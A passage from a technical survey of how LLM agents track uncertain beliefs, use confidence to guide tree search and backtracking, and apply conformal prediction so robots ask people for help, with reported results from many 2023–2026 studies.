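The fourth row is the best evidence that degrees of certainty help, because it changes little else. The loss there is 4.5 points for one model and 14 for the other. The drop of over 33 points for plain summaries is less informative because that version also did not train the model that writes them. Compared with a version whose belief model was also fixed, plain summaries score 11 or 12 points lower. In the cooking game, Qwen3-4B did better with the full history, succeeding 75.5% of the time, than with *Agent-BRACE*, at 69%.

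The certainty words were not well calibrated. Singh and colleagues converted them to probabilities and found that the Brier score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28 by step 14, still worse than the 0.25 of a constant 50% forecast. The conversion may partly explain these poor scores, because it treats "unknown" as a probability of zero, so an agent that admits ignorance about a true statement gets the worst possible score. The beliefs were still useful for choosing actions, but "probable" in such a belief can't be taken to mean a 75% chance.

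### Leaving the arithmetic to software

A language model can also supply the model of the world and leave the updating to ordinary code. For the tiger problem, the observation probabilities fit into a few lines:

```
def listen(tiger):
    if random() < 0.85:
        return tiger
    return other_side(tiger)
```

Similar functions describe the starting state, the transitions and the rewards, and a classical planner can run them to simulate possible futures. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses a language model to guide the search for such programs. Code is attractive here because it can be checked against data. If a program sets the accuracy of fare searches at 85% but the logs show 70%, the developer or the model can correct the program.

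In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) wrote the probabilities by hand, had software compute the exact belief, and showed GPT-4o only that belief. In 40 rounds of the tiger problem, each starting with one free reading, GPT-4o listened another 1.45 times on average, chose the right door in 95% of rounds and averaged +3.06 points. When it saw only the latest reading, it opened a door immediately every time, chose the right one in 80% of rounds and averaged −12 points. The result was identical when it wrote its own belief in words. That version never took a second reading to combine with the first, so the experiment shows that it failed to gather evidence, not that it failed to combine it.

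The advantage of the exact belief is also less secure than these figures suggest. In a second run of 25 rounds with the same set-up, GPT-4o chose correctly in only 84% and averaged −9.23. An agent that waited for a lead of two would be right 97% of the time, so GPT-4o seems to have sometimes misused the exact belief. In a larger problem, a simulated attack on a network with 64 possible states, the written belief had the highest average score (7.87, against −2.80 for the exact belief and −5.40 for no belief), but the intervals overlap too much to rank the three. Chattopadhayay and Halder had planned to include two classical planners and stronger language-model baselines but lacked the budget.

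### Weighing a handful of hypotheses

When nobody can list all the possible states, an agent can work with a few plausible ones. Suppose the payment page shows a fare $60 higher than the search did, and a language model proposes three explanations. The agent then checks a second flight and finds the same $60 difference. The model estimates how likely that finding is under each explanation. Software then multiplies each explanation's prior probability by that estimate and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

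| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of the same gap | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search omits a tax | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| The cabins differ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| The record is out of date | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

This is the POMDP update applied to a short list, and the resulting numbers are only as accurate as the model's guesses in the third column. Particle filters do the same with hundreds of sampled states, dropping unlikely ones and copying likely ones as evidence comes in.

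*LAMB* (2026) replaces the written explanations with learned vectors. One vector holds what all the hypotheses have in common, several others hold what distinguishes them, and weights determine how much each counts. A trained network updates all of these after every action and observation, and converts them into a fixed number of inputs for the language model that acts. During training, the belief must predict facts that are available in the simulator but hidden from the agent. The belief stays the same size however long the task runs, but a person can no longer read it.

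### Beliefs that drift from the evidence

Language models do not reliably follow Bayes' rule when they update beliefs themselves. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, asked Llama-3.1-70B for 1,084 beliefs about an opponent's cards in two-player poker. A correct update uses both the cards in view and the opponent's betting. The model's answers were closer to a calculation from the cards alone than to the correct update, as if it had made little use of the betting. The difference was small but clear (0.014 on a scale of distance between distributions, with an interval of 0.011 to 0.017), and the model is old.

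Errors of this kind can grow. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure a belief's distance from the truth as $-\log b(s^*)$, where $s^*$ is the true state. They assume that, beyond some distance, each update's error is at least proportional to that distance. Under this assumption, an agent whose belief is far enough from the truth stops making progress on average and keeps asking uninformative questions. Measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters were consistent with the assumption in one task, inferring a user's taste in films.

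This also harms training. Reinforcement learning on such tasks rewards only the final result, so it penalizes a good early question if the agent later stops making progress. Zou and colleagues' method, T³, therefore ends a practice run once the set of remaining possibilities stops shrinking. In a game of guessing a hidden number, for example, the run ends when the agent guesses a number that earlier feedback has ruled out. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers for Qwen2.5-7B under three standard training algorithms, without and with T³.

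| Task | Untrained | PPO | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a number | 20.9 | 91.6 → 94.0 | 61.3 → 91.4 | 96.1 → 99.7 |
| Identifying a hidden circuit | 12.5 | 61.7 → 77.8 | 79.3 → 81.3 | 77.7 → 81.0 |
| Recommending a film | 27.7 | 24.3 → 38.0 | 12.0 → 32.7 | 14.7 → 55.7 |

In the film task, ordinary training made the model worse than no training, and T³ reversed that. But some of the benefit of T³ may have little to do with beliefs. Ending PPO runs at random, with a 10% chance at each step, raised the circuit score from 61.7 to 69.0, nearly half the gain from T³. A higher chance of random stopping hurt performance. For the film tasks, the stopping rule compared the agent's estimate with the user's true preferences, which a company training an agent on real customers would not have.

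### When the truth is not on the list

Bayes' rule only redistributes belief among the states the agent has considered. If the $60 gap in the example comes from a currency conversion the agent didn't consider, no amount of evidence will make it believe that explanation, because a state with zero probability stays at zero. The probabilities of the other explanations still add up to 100%, so the agent can look confident even when all of them are wrong. Zou and colleagues' count of remaining possibilities has the same limit, since it measures distance from the truth only if the true state is among them.

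The denominator of the update is the probability the agent gave to what it then observed. In the fare example it was 0.35, the sum of the products. A value of 0.01 would be a partial warning, because it would mean that none of the explanations had predicted the observation and that the agent should look for new ones.

That warning fails when the state missing from the model produces observations the agent already expects. Suppose the tiger's sounds echo, so that in 15% of rounds every reading comes from the wrong side, just as repeated searches of a wrong fare record return the same wrong fare. A second reading adds no information, so opening is still worth −6.5. But an agent that assumes independent errors computes a 0.97 probability for the tiger's location after two matching readings, and opens. Listening longer won't easily reveal the mistake, because ten identical readings in a row have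 a probability of about 20% even with independent errors. The designer has to include the echo as a possible state from the start.

### Beliefs that part from actions

An accurate belief is of little use if something else determines the action. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this without access to the model's internals or assumptions about its preferences. The researchers ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation with the same facts, what it would do. If the stated probability captures all the model's information about the diagnosis, also knowing the chosen action should not improve predictions of who has the disease. A second check is that actions shift consistently as the stated probability rises, since an agent that answers and acts at random would pass the first.

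In four medical settings, the actions improved the predictions, so the models had information that their stated probabilities left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The airline agent's stated 70% may therefore not fully explain why it paid, even if the 70% is calibrated.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measure how far an action's expected reward falls below that of the best action under the agent's own belief. In the tiger problem, an agent that opens a door it believes is safe with probability 0.85 expects a reward of −6.5. Listening gives −1, so the gap on a single step is 5.5. Knowing the tiger's position would have added another 11 points, the difference between the reward of 10 for opening the safe door and the −1 for listening. Okcu and colleagues count those points separately, as the value of perfect information,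 because they reflect what the agent doesn't know rather than how badly it acted on its belief.

One study tested gpt-oss-20b in a small maze with a key and a locked door, over 3,194 decisions. Probes read the model's belief about its situation from its hidden states, and a second fitted model estimated how gpt-oss-20b valued each position.

| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
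| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Entropy of the belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to those its belief supported, but the belief became more spread out. If the measurements are right, reasoning helped the model use what it knew but did not make it more certain of where it was.

The probes may account for some of this. They identified the exact position in 35% of held-out cases before reasoning and 13% afterwards, so the wider spread could mean that the position became harder for the probes to decode rather than that the model grew less sure of it. The fitted values predicted 29% of actions before reasoning, barely better than guessing among four directions, and 45% after. The maze was also fully visible, which makes it an odd test of beliefs about hidden states. Three individual failures are easier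 to interpret. In each, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

The gap may open before the agent states what it will do. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) found that agents playing poker mostly acted on their stated conclusions, but that those conclusions often did not follow from their reasoning. Okcu and colleagues got compatible results by interrupting a model as it reasoned and forcing it to choose. Its preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had settled a median of 523 tokens earlier. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) likewise concludes that models have only limited ability to report which considerations drive their decisions.

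*Agent-BRACE* and the *Belief-State Engine* withhold the history from the model, so its action can depend only on the recorded belief and the few other inputs it receives. The model can still choose badly, as GPT-4o did when given an exact belief. For a decision as simple as the one in the tiger problem, software could compare the belief with a threshold without using the model.

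## Using confidence to guide search and backtracking

An agent that is unsure which action is best can try several and keep the one that works out. For example, an airline's agent might open the Saturday fares, find nothing cheap, then go back and try Sunday. Tree search does this systematically. It stores each situation the agent reaches as a node, and each action leads to a new one. At a promising node, the model proposes several actions. The search scores the results, continues from the best one, and returns to an earlier node when the scores fall. The scores are usually a model's own estimates of how well a path is going, so errors in those estimates can send the agent down the wrong path.

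Early search methods searched over reasoning instead of actions. In 2023, Tree of Thoughts explored alternative lines of reasoning and used a language model's evaluations to choose among them. Self-evaluation guided beam search, from the same year, kept only the best few partial answers at each step. Neither used feedback from outside the model. *Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) applied search to websites, using a model to score screenshots of the pages reached. In more recent work, the model learns to search. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the model chooses which saved state to return to, and its training covers whole searches. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how a model can learn when to explore and backtrack.

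### Language Agent Tree Search

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, combined search with real actions. Their algorithm, LATS, adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which programs also use to play Go. It repeats six operations:

1. **Selection:** start at the first node and keep moving to the child with the highest selection score, until reaching a node without children.
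2. **Expansion:** sample several actions there, carry out each one, and add the results as new nodes.
3. **Evaluation:** give each new node a value.
4. **Simulation:** continue from the node with the highest value until the attempt ends. Despite the name, these are real actions.
5. **Backpropagation:** use the result to update every node on the path.
6. **Reflection:** after a failure, have the model write down what went wrong, and include this in later prompts.

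The selection score of a node $s$ with parent $p$ is

$$\text{UCT}(s)=V(s)+w\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(p)}{N(s)}}$$

where $V$ is the node's value, $N$ counts visits, and $w$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has visited the Saturday fares eight times, with a value of 0.6, and the Sunday fares twice, with a value of 0.5. If $w=0.1$, the scores are 0.65 and 0.61, and the search stays with Saturday. If $w=0.5$, they are 0.87 and 1.04, and it tries Sunday.

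A new node's value combines two kinds of confidence:

$$V(s)=\lambda\,\text{LM}(s)+(1-\lambda)\,\text{SC}(s)$$

$\text{LM}(s)$ is the score the model gives the path after seeing the latest observation. $\text{SC}(s)$ is higher if the same action appears repeatedly among the samples. Backpropagation then averages the actual results into the node's value. If the Sunday node has a value of 0.5 after two visits and a third attempt fails, its value drops to 0.33.

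On 100 HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, LATS answered 63% correctly, compared with 32% for a single attempt and 38% for the best of many separate attempts. Without the model's own scores, LATS answered only 37% correctly, so its advantage over separate attempts depended on self-evaluation. But every method received feedback on whether an answer was correct, which an agent in real use, such as an airline's, would not have. HumanEval, a programming test, is closer to real use because the search relied on tests that the model had written itself. There, LATS raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 56.9% to 83.8%. Search also uses a lot of computation, with a successful LATS search on HotpotQA taking about 173,000 tokens on average.

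### Confidence as a reason to go back

The exploration bonus in LATS depends only on visit counts. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WebUncertainty*, also use the model's stated confidence in each proposed action. Their bonus is proportional to that confidence, so the search first explores the actions the model already prefers. A separate rule determines what happens when an action leads to a state that scores badly. It uses the average confidence $E$ across the proposed actions and the normalized entropy $H$, which is 1 when the model rates all of them equally:

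$$\text{epistemic}=1-E,\qquad \text{aleatoric}=H\times E$$

| Epistemic | Aleatoric | Response to a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Penalize the path heavily |
| High | Low | Go back and try a sibling of the earlier node |
| Low | High | Try another proposed action at the same node |
| Low | Low | Propose new actions |

The responses are sensible, but the measurements are doubtful. Suppose the model gives one action a confidence of 0.9 and two others 0.1 each. It strongly favors one action, yet the average confidence is 0.37, so the formula gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.63. The two measures also cannot add up to more than 1, so both can count as high only if their thresholds are low.

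With GPT-4 Turbo, WebUncertainty completed 46.9% of the 812 tasks in WebArena, a set of simulated websites. WebPilot, an earlier tree search, completed 37.6%, and AgentOccam, which uses no tree search, completed 43.1%. WebUncertainty also changes how the agent plans, so its lead can't be attributed to the uncertainty rules alone.

In *CPNav* (2026), a robot looking for an object uses a simpler trigger. When the model chooses to turn around, the robot returns to its previous position and tries the untried action with the highest confidence. Any such trigger depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. In the ALFWorld experiments by Lin and colleagues, the models' stated confidence averaged about 0.85 at their first error, so a low-confidence trigger would often have missed it.

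### Spending more computation on doubtful steps

Uncertainty can also determine how much computation a step gets. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, tested a method called CATTS, which chooses among actions but never backtracks. At each step, the agent samples five actions, groups those with the same meaning and counts the votes. If one action clearly leads, the agent takes it. If the vote is close, the agent calls the same model again as an arbiter to choose the action.

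The table shows success rates for gpt-oss-120b, with tokens per task in brackets. WebArena-Lite has 165 tasks on simulated sites, and Online-Mind2Web has 300 on real ones.

| Method | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 38.8% (96,000) | 22.6% (169,000) |
| Majority of 5 | 42.4% (460,000) | 20.2% (888,000) |
| Majority of 20 | 43.0% (1.8 million) | 15.1% (3.6 million) |
| Arbiter at every step | 42.8% (442,000) | 27.4% (960,000) |
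| CATTS, triggered by a small lead | 47.9% (405,000) | 30.0% (906,000) |
| CATTS, triggered by high entropy | 45.5% (409,000) | 32.0% (922,000) |

More votes made the agent worse on real websites, probably because actions that differed only in wording split the vote. CATTS did better than using an arbiter at every step and used fewer tokens, but it still used four to five times as many tokens as a single sample.

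The arbiter may lower the success rate when the votes already agree. Runs in which it never overruled a strong majority succeeded 46.9% of the time, compared with 35.0% for runs in which it did. Task difficulty may explain some of that gap, since harder tasks can take more steps and so give the arbiter more chances to overrule a majority.

Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to tree search in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*. Their method uses the value of each proposed step to choose which ones to pursue, and the variety among the proposals to choose how many. If the proposals are nearly the same, the search keeps fewer of them and explores each less. On 500 competition mathematics problems, this cut the tokens that Qwen3-32B used in one Monte Carlo search from 134,000 to 14,000 per problem, while accuracy went from 88% to 89%. Most other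 savings were smaller, often 20% to 50%. If a model confidently proposes the same wrong step every time, the method may search too little to find an alternative.

### Choosing the most informative question

A search can also look for the question that would reduce uncertainty most. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) have a model propose several yes-or-no questions, simulate both answers to each, and look a few questions ahead. If a fraction $p$ of the remaining possibilities would produce a "yes", the expected information gain is

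$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

If eight bookings match a customer's description, a question that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single booking from the other seven provides 0.54 bits. Hu and colleagues use this information gain as a reward, adjust it to favour even splits more strongly, and add up the rewards along each simulated conversation.

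The method raised GPT-4's success rate at technical troubleshooting from 43.7% to 67.3% when the model had a list of the possible faults. GPT-4 reached 92.5% on medical diagnosis with the method, compared with 86.7% with a version of Tree of Thoughts that used about the same number of tokens.

On one diagnosis dataset with five possible diseases, success fell from 97.0% to 49.1% when the model had to come up with the list of possibilities itself. The method also assumes that each answer rules out possibilities completely, but a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19. A belief update would only lower the estimated probability of the disease.

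### Why the best score is too high

Searching for the highest score also favors plans that the scorer overrates by chance. If every plan has a true value of 0.5 and the scorer adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the plan with the highest score is the one with the largest upward error, and it is no better than the others.

| Plans compared | Average of the best score | Chance that the best score exceeds 0.6 |
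|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.62 | 58% |
| 20 | 0.69 | 97% |

Even if each plan's score is unbiased, keeping only the highest introduces an upward bias. An airline that lets its agent pay whenever a plan scores above 0.6 would therefore approve far more bad plans just because the agent considered more plans.

This is the optimizer's curse, a name that goes back to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the average excess for normally distributed scores as

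$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws (1.16 for five). If the plans' true values also vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of five scores 0.66 on average and is really worth 0.58. Choosing among plans still helps, but only by half as much as the score suggests.

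The same effect can inflate published results. The 47.9% for CATTS is the score of the best of several thresholds tried on the same tasks, and the average over all thresholds was 45.6%. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) avoids this problem in prompt optimization by picking the best candidate on one half of the data and measuring it on the other. An agent can similarly rescore its chosen plan with fresh samples.

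Rescoring does not remove errors that the scorer makes every time. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) lists several such errors in language models that judge answers, including a preference for longer answers and for ones that resemble their own. With enough candidates, a search will find plans that score well because of these preferences. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes how the score then keeps rising as the number of candidates grows, while true quality peaks and then falls.

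Selecting the highest-scoring option also favours options with noisier scores. In *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning*, Song, Ma and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a model trained to score mathematical reasoning gave a wrong step 0.85 and a correct one 0.76. When they repeated the scoring with parts of the network randomly switched off, the standard deviation was 0.18 for the wrong step and 0.03 for the correct one. Subtracting one standard deviation would reverse the ranking, to 0.67 against 0.73. Adding it, as an exploration bonus does, would increase the wrong step's lead. A bonus makes sense while the search can still learn more about an option, but not when the agent is about to commit to it.

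Song and colleagues' method rescores promising but uncertain steps. They also prove that expected losses grow more slowly with the number of steps if the search averages more scores over time and adds an uncertainty bonus. The benefit comes from the averaging, because the proof gives every candidate at a step the same bonus, which cannot affect the choice. Averaging helps only if the scorer's errors average out to zero.

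### How accurate the scorer must be

*Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026) splits the gain from choosing among $K$ actions into two parts:

$$\text{gain over a random choice}=\underbrace{H_K}_{\text{candidate opportunity}}-\underbrace{\mathcal{R}_K}_{\text{selection loss}}$$

Candidate opportunity is how much better the best action is than the average one, and selection loss is how much worse the chosen action is than the best.

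*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows how quickly the loss can grow. A small model answered each school mathematics problem 32 times, and a verifier picked one of the answers.

| Selection method | Correct |
|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 20.9% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% reversed | 28.7% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |

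The possible gain was 56 percentage points, and a verifier with a 10% error rate lost 24 of them. Much of this loss comes from hard problems. If only one of 32 answers is correct, such a verifier also approves about three wrong ones, so a random pick from the approved answers is correct about 27% of the time.

Tree search can require more accurate scores than choosing among complete answers, because an early scoring error can commit all later search to the wrong branch. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) simulated evaluators of different accuracy on database queries and mathematics. Up to an accuracy of 80%, tree search did worse than generating several complete answers and picking the best. It needed about 90% accuracy to do clearly better.

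Most models of the time could not judge programs accurately enough to guide tree search well. Given one correct and one wrong program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher in about 76% of pairs on two sets of database queries and 94% on school mathematics. Running the programs and showing the evaluator the results raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 67% to 90% on one of the database sets. Even with this improvement, tree search answered 66% of the queries correctly, compared with 67% for simple selection. On the other database set, tree search took 10 to 20 times as long as simple selection.

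Newer evaluators are good enough to improve task success by choosing among candidate actions. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a model picks the next action from several candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from one to nine raised success from 48.7% to 55.7% on customer-service tasks and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. These results do not show whether newer models meet the 90% standard, because the tests involve no backtracking and measure task success instead of how often the verifier ranks two actions correctly. The standard also comes from programs written by one model, CodeLlama-13B, so the requirement for today's agents could be higher or lower.

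### Searching where actions cannot be undone

Backtracking is easy when the search involves only text, because the software can restore an earlier version of the transcript. It is harder on a live website. If the agent has paid for a flight, deleting the payment from its transcript does not refund the money. A message sent to a customer can't be undone this way either. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LATS assumes the agent can return to earlier states.

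*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) designed a tree search for web agents around this problem. It separates safe actions, such as scrolling, from destructive ones, which change stored data. Before a click, it looks for warning signs, such as a button that does more than search or navigate, and postpones the actions it flags. After the click, it checks the browser's network traffic, since requests that send data usually change something on the server. If the action was destructive, the search discards all earlier states and starts a new tree from the current page. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance turned out to be destructive.

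Repeating the same actions may lead to a different page, even when those actions are safe to repeat. WebOperator therefore retraces its steps in a separate browser tab, compares each page with a saved copy, and abandons the attempt if a page has changed. On sites that change constantly, every attempt may fail. Matching pages also don't prove that nothing has changed, because the agent can't see the server's data. For example, a page may show the same fare after the last seat has gone.

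Dihan and colleagues added these parts one at a time on 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o.

| Version | Tasks completed | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| One proposed action at a time | 74 | 9.3 |
| The same, without impossible actions | 83 | 8.7 |
| Several varied proposals, no tree search | 85 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary tree search added | 80 | 24.8 |
| Full system | 93 | 31.3 |

Ordinary tree search completed five fewer tasks than the baseline without tree search, while the full system completed eight more than that baseline. Filtering out impossible actions worked about as well as the whole search procedure, without generating more actions.

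Across all 812 tasks, success rose from 24.4% with a limit of 5 steps to 42.7% with 10 and 54.6% with 20. Many tasks cannot be finished in 5 steps, so part of this increase is not due to search.

### Simulating before acting

A model can predict what an action would do instead of carrying it out. RAP, a method from 2023, runs its whole tree search on a language model's predictions. InferAct, which Dihan and colleagues describe, has a second model simulate risky actions and warns the user before the agent takes them. With such predictions, the airline agent could compare several payments without making any.

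The predictions can be wrong, and their errors compound over a long simulation as errors in real steps do. How much this matters depends on what the model already knows. With GPT-3.5, RAP answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions, close to the 63% that LATS achieved with real Wikipedia searches. On HumanEval, RAP reached 63.1%, while LATS, which could run code, reached 83.8%. The two methods also differ in other ways, but feedback from running the code probably accounts for much of that gap.

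Simulating one outcome per action may not be enough. For example, a customer might accept or reject a proposed flight. *PlanU* (2025) therefore lets a single action in the search tree lead to several states.

Search makes a simulator's mistakes more harmful because it favours plans that the simulator scores too highly. Suppose the simulator leaves out the airline's ban on changing basic economy tickets. Changing the ticket then looks cheaper and quicker than cancelling and rebooking, so the search will choose it. More simulated attempts would only make the agent more confident in that plan, whereas software that checks the plan against the airline's written rules could reject it.

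## Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction uses an agent's confidence scores to narrow its options to a set that includes the right one at a chosen rate. The scores alone don't show how often the agent will be wrong if it acts on them. The method uses past cases with known answers to set a cut-off, then keeps every option whose confidence reaches it. The agent can act if one option remains, or ask a person to choose if several do.

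Suppose a robot has to choose among several actions, and its operator accepts a 15% error rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, works like this:

1. Collect calibration examples. Here they are 20 past tasks for which a person has marked the right action.
2. Give each example a score for how poorly the right action fits the model's confidence. The usual score is one minus that confidence, so a right action with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.1.
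3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\rceil$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate. Since 21 × 0.85 = 17.85, this is the 18th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.62.
4. For a new task, keep every option that scores at most 0.62, which means a confidence of at least 0.38.

If the model gives three options confidences of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, two remain in the prediction set and the robot asks for help. If the confidences are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, only one remains, so the robot acts on it.

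If the new task comes from the same source as the 20 examples, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the 21 positions when all the scores are ranked. It is therefore among the lowest 18 with probability 18/21, or about 86%. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate, though inaccurate confidences lead to a lower cut-off and longer lists.

A small calibration set limits how low an error rate an operator can demand. With 20 calibration scores and a 4% error rate, the formula sets the threshold at the 21st score, which doesn't exist. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard rule for this case, which is to set the threshold to infinity, so every option stays.

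The 85% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 20 examples, one set in 100 gives a cut-off that keeps the right action less than about 64% of the time. With 400 examples, that figure rises to about 81%. An operator who wants at least 85% from 99 out of 100 sets of 400 examples has to aim for about 89%.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied this method to robots that use a language model to plan. In one of their examples, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Their method, KnowNo, has four stages:

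1. The language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, and writes four different actions, labelled A to D. Software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model receives all five as a multiple-choice question. The probabilities it assigns to the five letters are the confidences.
3. The conformal cut-off removes the unlikely options.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it shows the person what remains and asks. The person picks the right action, supplies it if the answer is E, or stops the robot if the right option is missing.

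Scoring a single letter avoids the distortion that length and wording cause in the probability of a whole sentence or tool call.

If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong action only when the right option is missing from the set. The guarantee about sets therefore also applies to the robot's choice of action.

Because the confidences add up to 1, at most two options can reach a cut-off of 0.38. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies the same rule to groups of models that debate a question, gives the general limit as one divided by the cut-off, rounded down. If the cut-off is above 0.5, at most one option can remain, so the robot asks only when none does, and it then has no shortlist to show the person.

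### One cut-off for a whole task

In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent examples. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one calibration example. They defined the task's confidence as the lowest confidence the model gave to the right action at any step. If the right actions had confidences of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.80, the task has a confidence of 0.55 and a score of 1 − 0.55 = 0.45.

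The robot can apply the resulting cut-off one step at a time, without knowing what comes later, because

$$\min_t \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}\ge 1-\hat q\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat f(x^t)_{y^t}\ge 1-\hat q\ \text{ for every step } t$$

Here $\hat f(x^t)_{y^t}$ is the model's confidence in the right action $y^t$ given the input $x^t$ at step $t$, and $\hat q$ is the threshold score, such as 0.62. The lowest confidence across the steps passes exactly when the confidence at every step does.

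In the calibration tasks, the model's inputs come from runs in which every earlier action was right. A deployed robot also takes only right actions until a prediction set omits the right one, because before then it either takes the right action itself or gets it from the person. The guarantee already counts any run with such an omission as a failure, so the robot's own mistakes do not invalidate it.

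When several actions are acceptable, such as when a person asks for a soda and either of two would do, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the acceptable action with the highest confidence. In tasks with several steps, the person must then always pick the highest-ranked acceptable option, because any other choice could lead to situations that the calibration did not cover.

### Experiments with simulated and real robots

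Ren and colleagues ran their main experiments with PaLM 2-L, a Google model from 2023. In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about names, numbers or positions. The target success rate was 85%, and each method was tested in 200 trials for each kind of vagueness. KnowNo's success rate was closest to the target overall.

The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their confidences sum to the target success rate. This works only if the confidences are accurate, and Simple Set did not consistently reach the target. For the same success rate, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help. Another baseline counted how often the model chose each option across 20 different prompts. It sometimes did well but took 20 times as much computation. In some scenarios the model never chose the right option, so its success rate eventually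 stopped improving under stricter settings.

The table shows the results on real robots. In the first task, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with 50 trials each for KnowNo and Simple Set. In the second, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen. Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Options kept | Help rate |
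|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | – | 0 |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 2.22 | 67% of tasks |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 2.38 | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | – | 0 |

In the kitchen, KnowNo completed 76% of tasks despite a target of 85%, because the guarantee covers only the choice of action. The robot can still fail to carry it out, for instance by dropping the bowl.

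KnowNo also asked for help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. A robot that asked about everything would meet the guarantee too, so the guarantee alone does not make a robot useful. Ren and colleagues show that their prediction sets are as small as possible on average, but only if the model's confidences are true probabilities. Even then, the smallest average set size does not necessarily mean the fewest questions, because the robot asks for help whenever more than one option remains.

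GPT-3.5, a worse model, favoured the letters D and E regardless of which options they labelled. In tests without a robot, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time with GPT-3.5, but it asked for help in 86% of the kitchen tasks. Newer models should need less help with clear instructions, but they would still have to ask which soda a person prefers, because the scene alone doesn't show it.

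### Reducing needless questions

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried to make the robot's uncertainty match the ambiguity of the task. Before deployment, a language model receives example tasks with their valid actions and explains in writing why they are valid. For each new task, the system finds the three most similar examples and adds their explanations to the prompt.

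They tested this on 200 household tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023. All figures are percentages, and the target for the two conformal methods was 85%.

| Method | Success | Asked for help | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when it did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Model writes the list of options | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
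| Introspective planning, model writes the list | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

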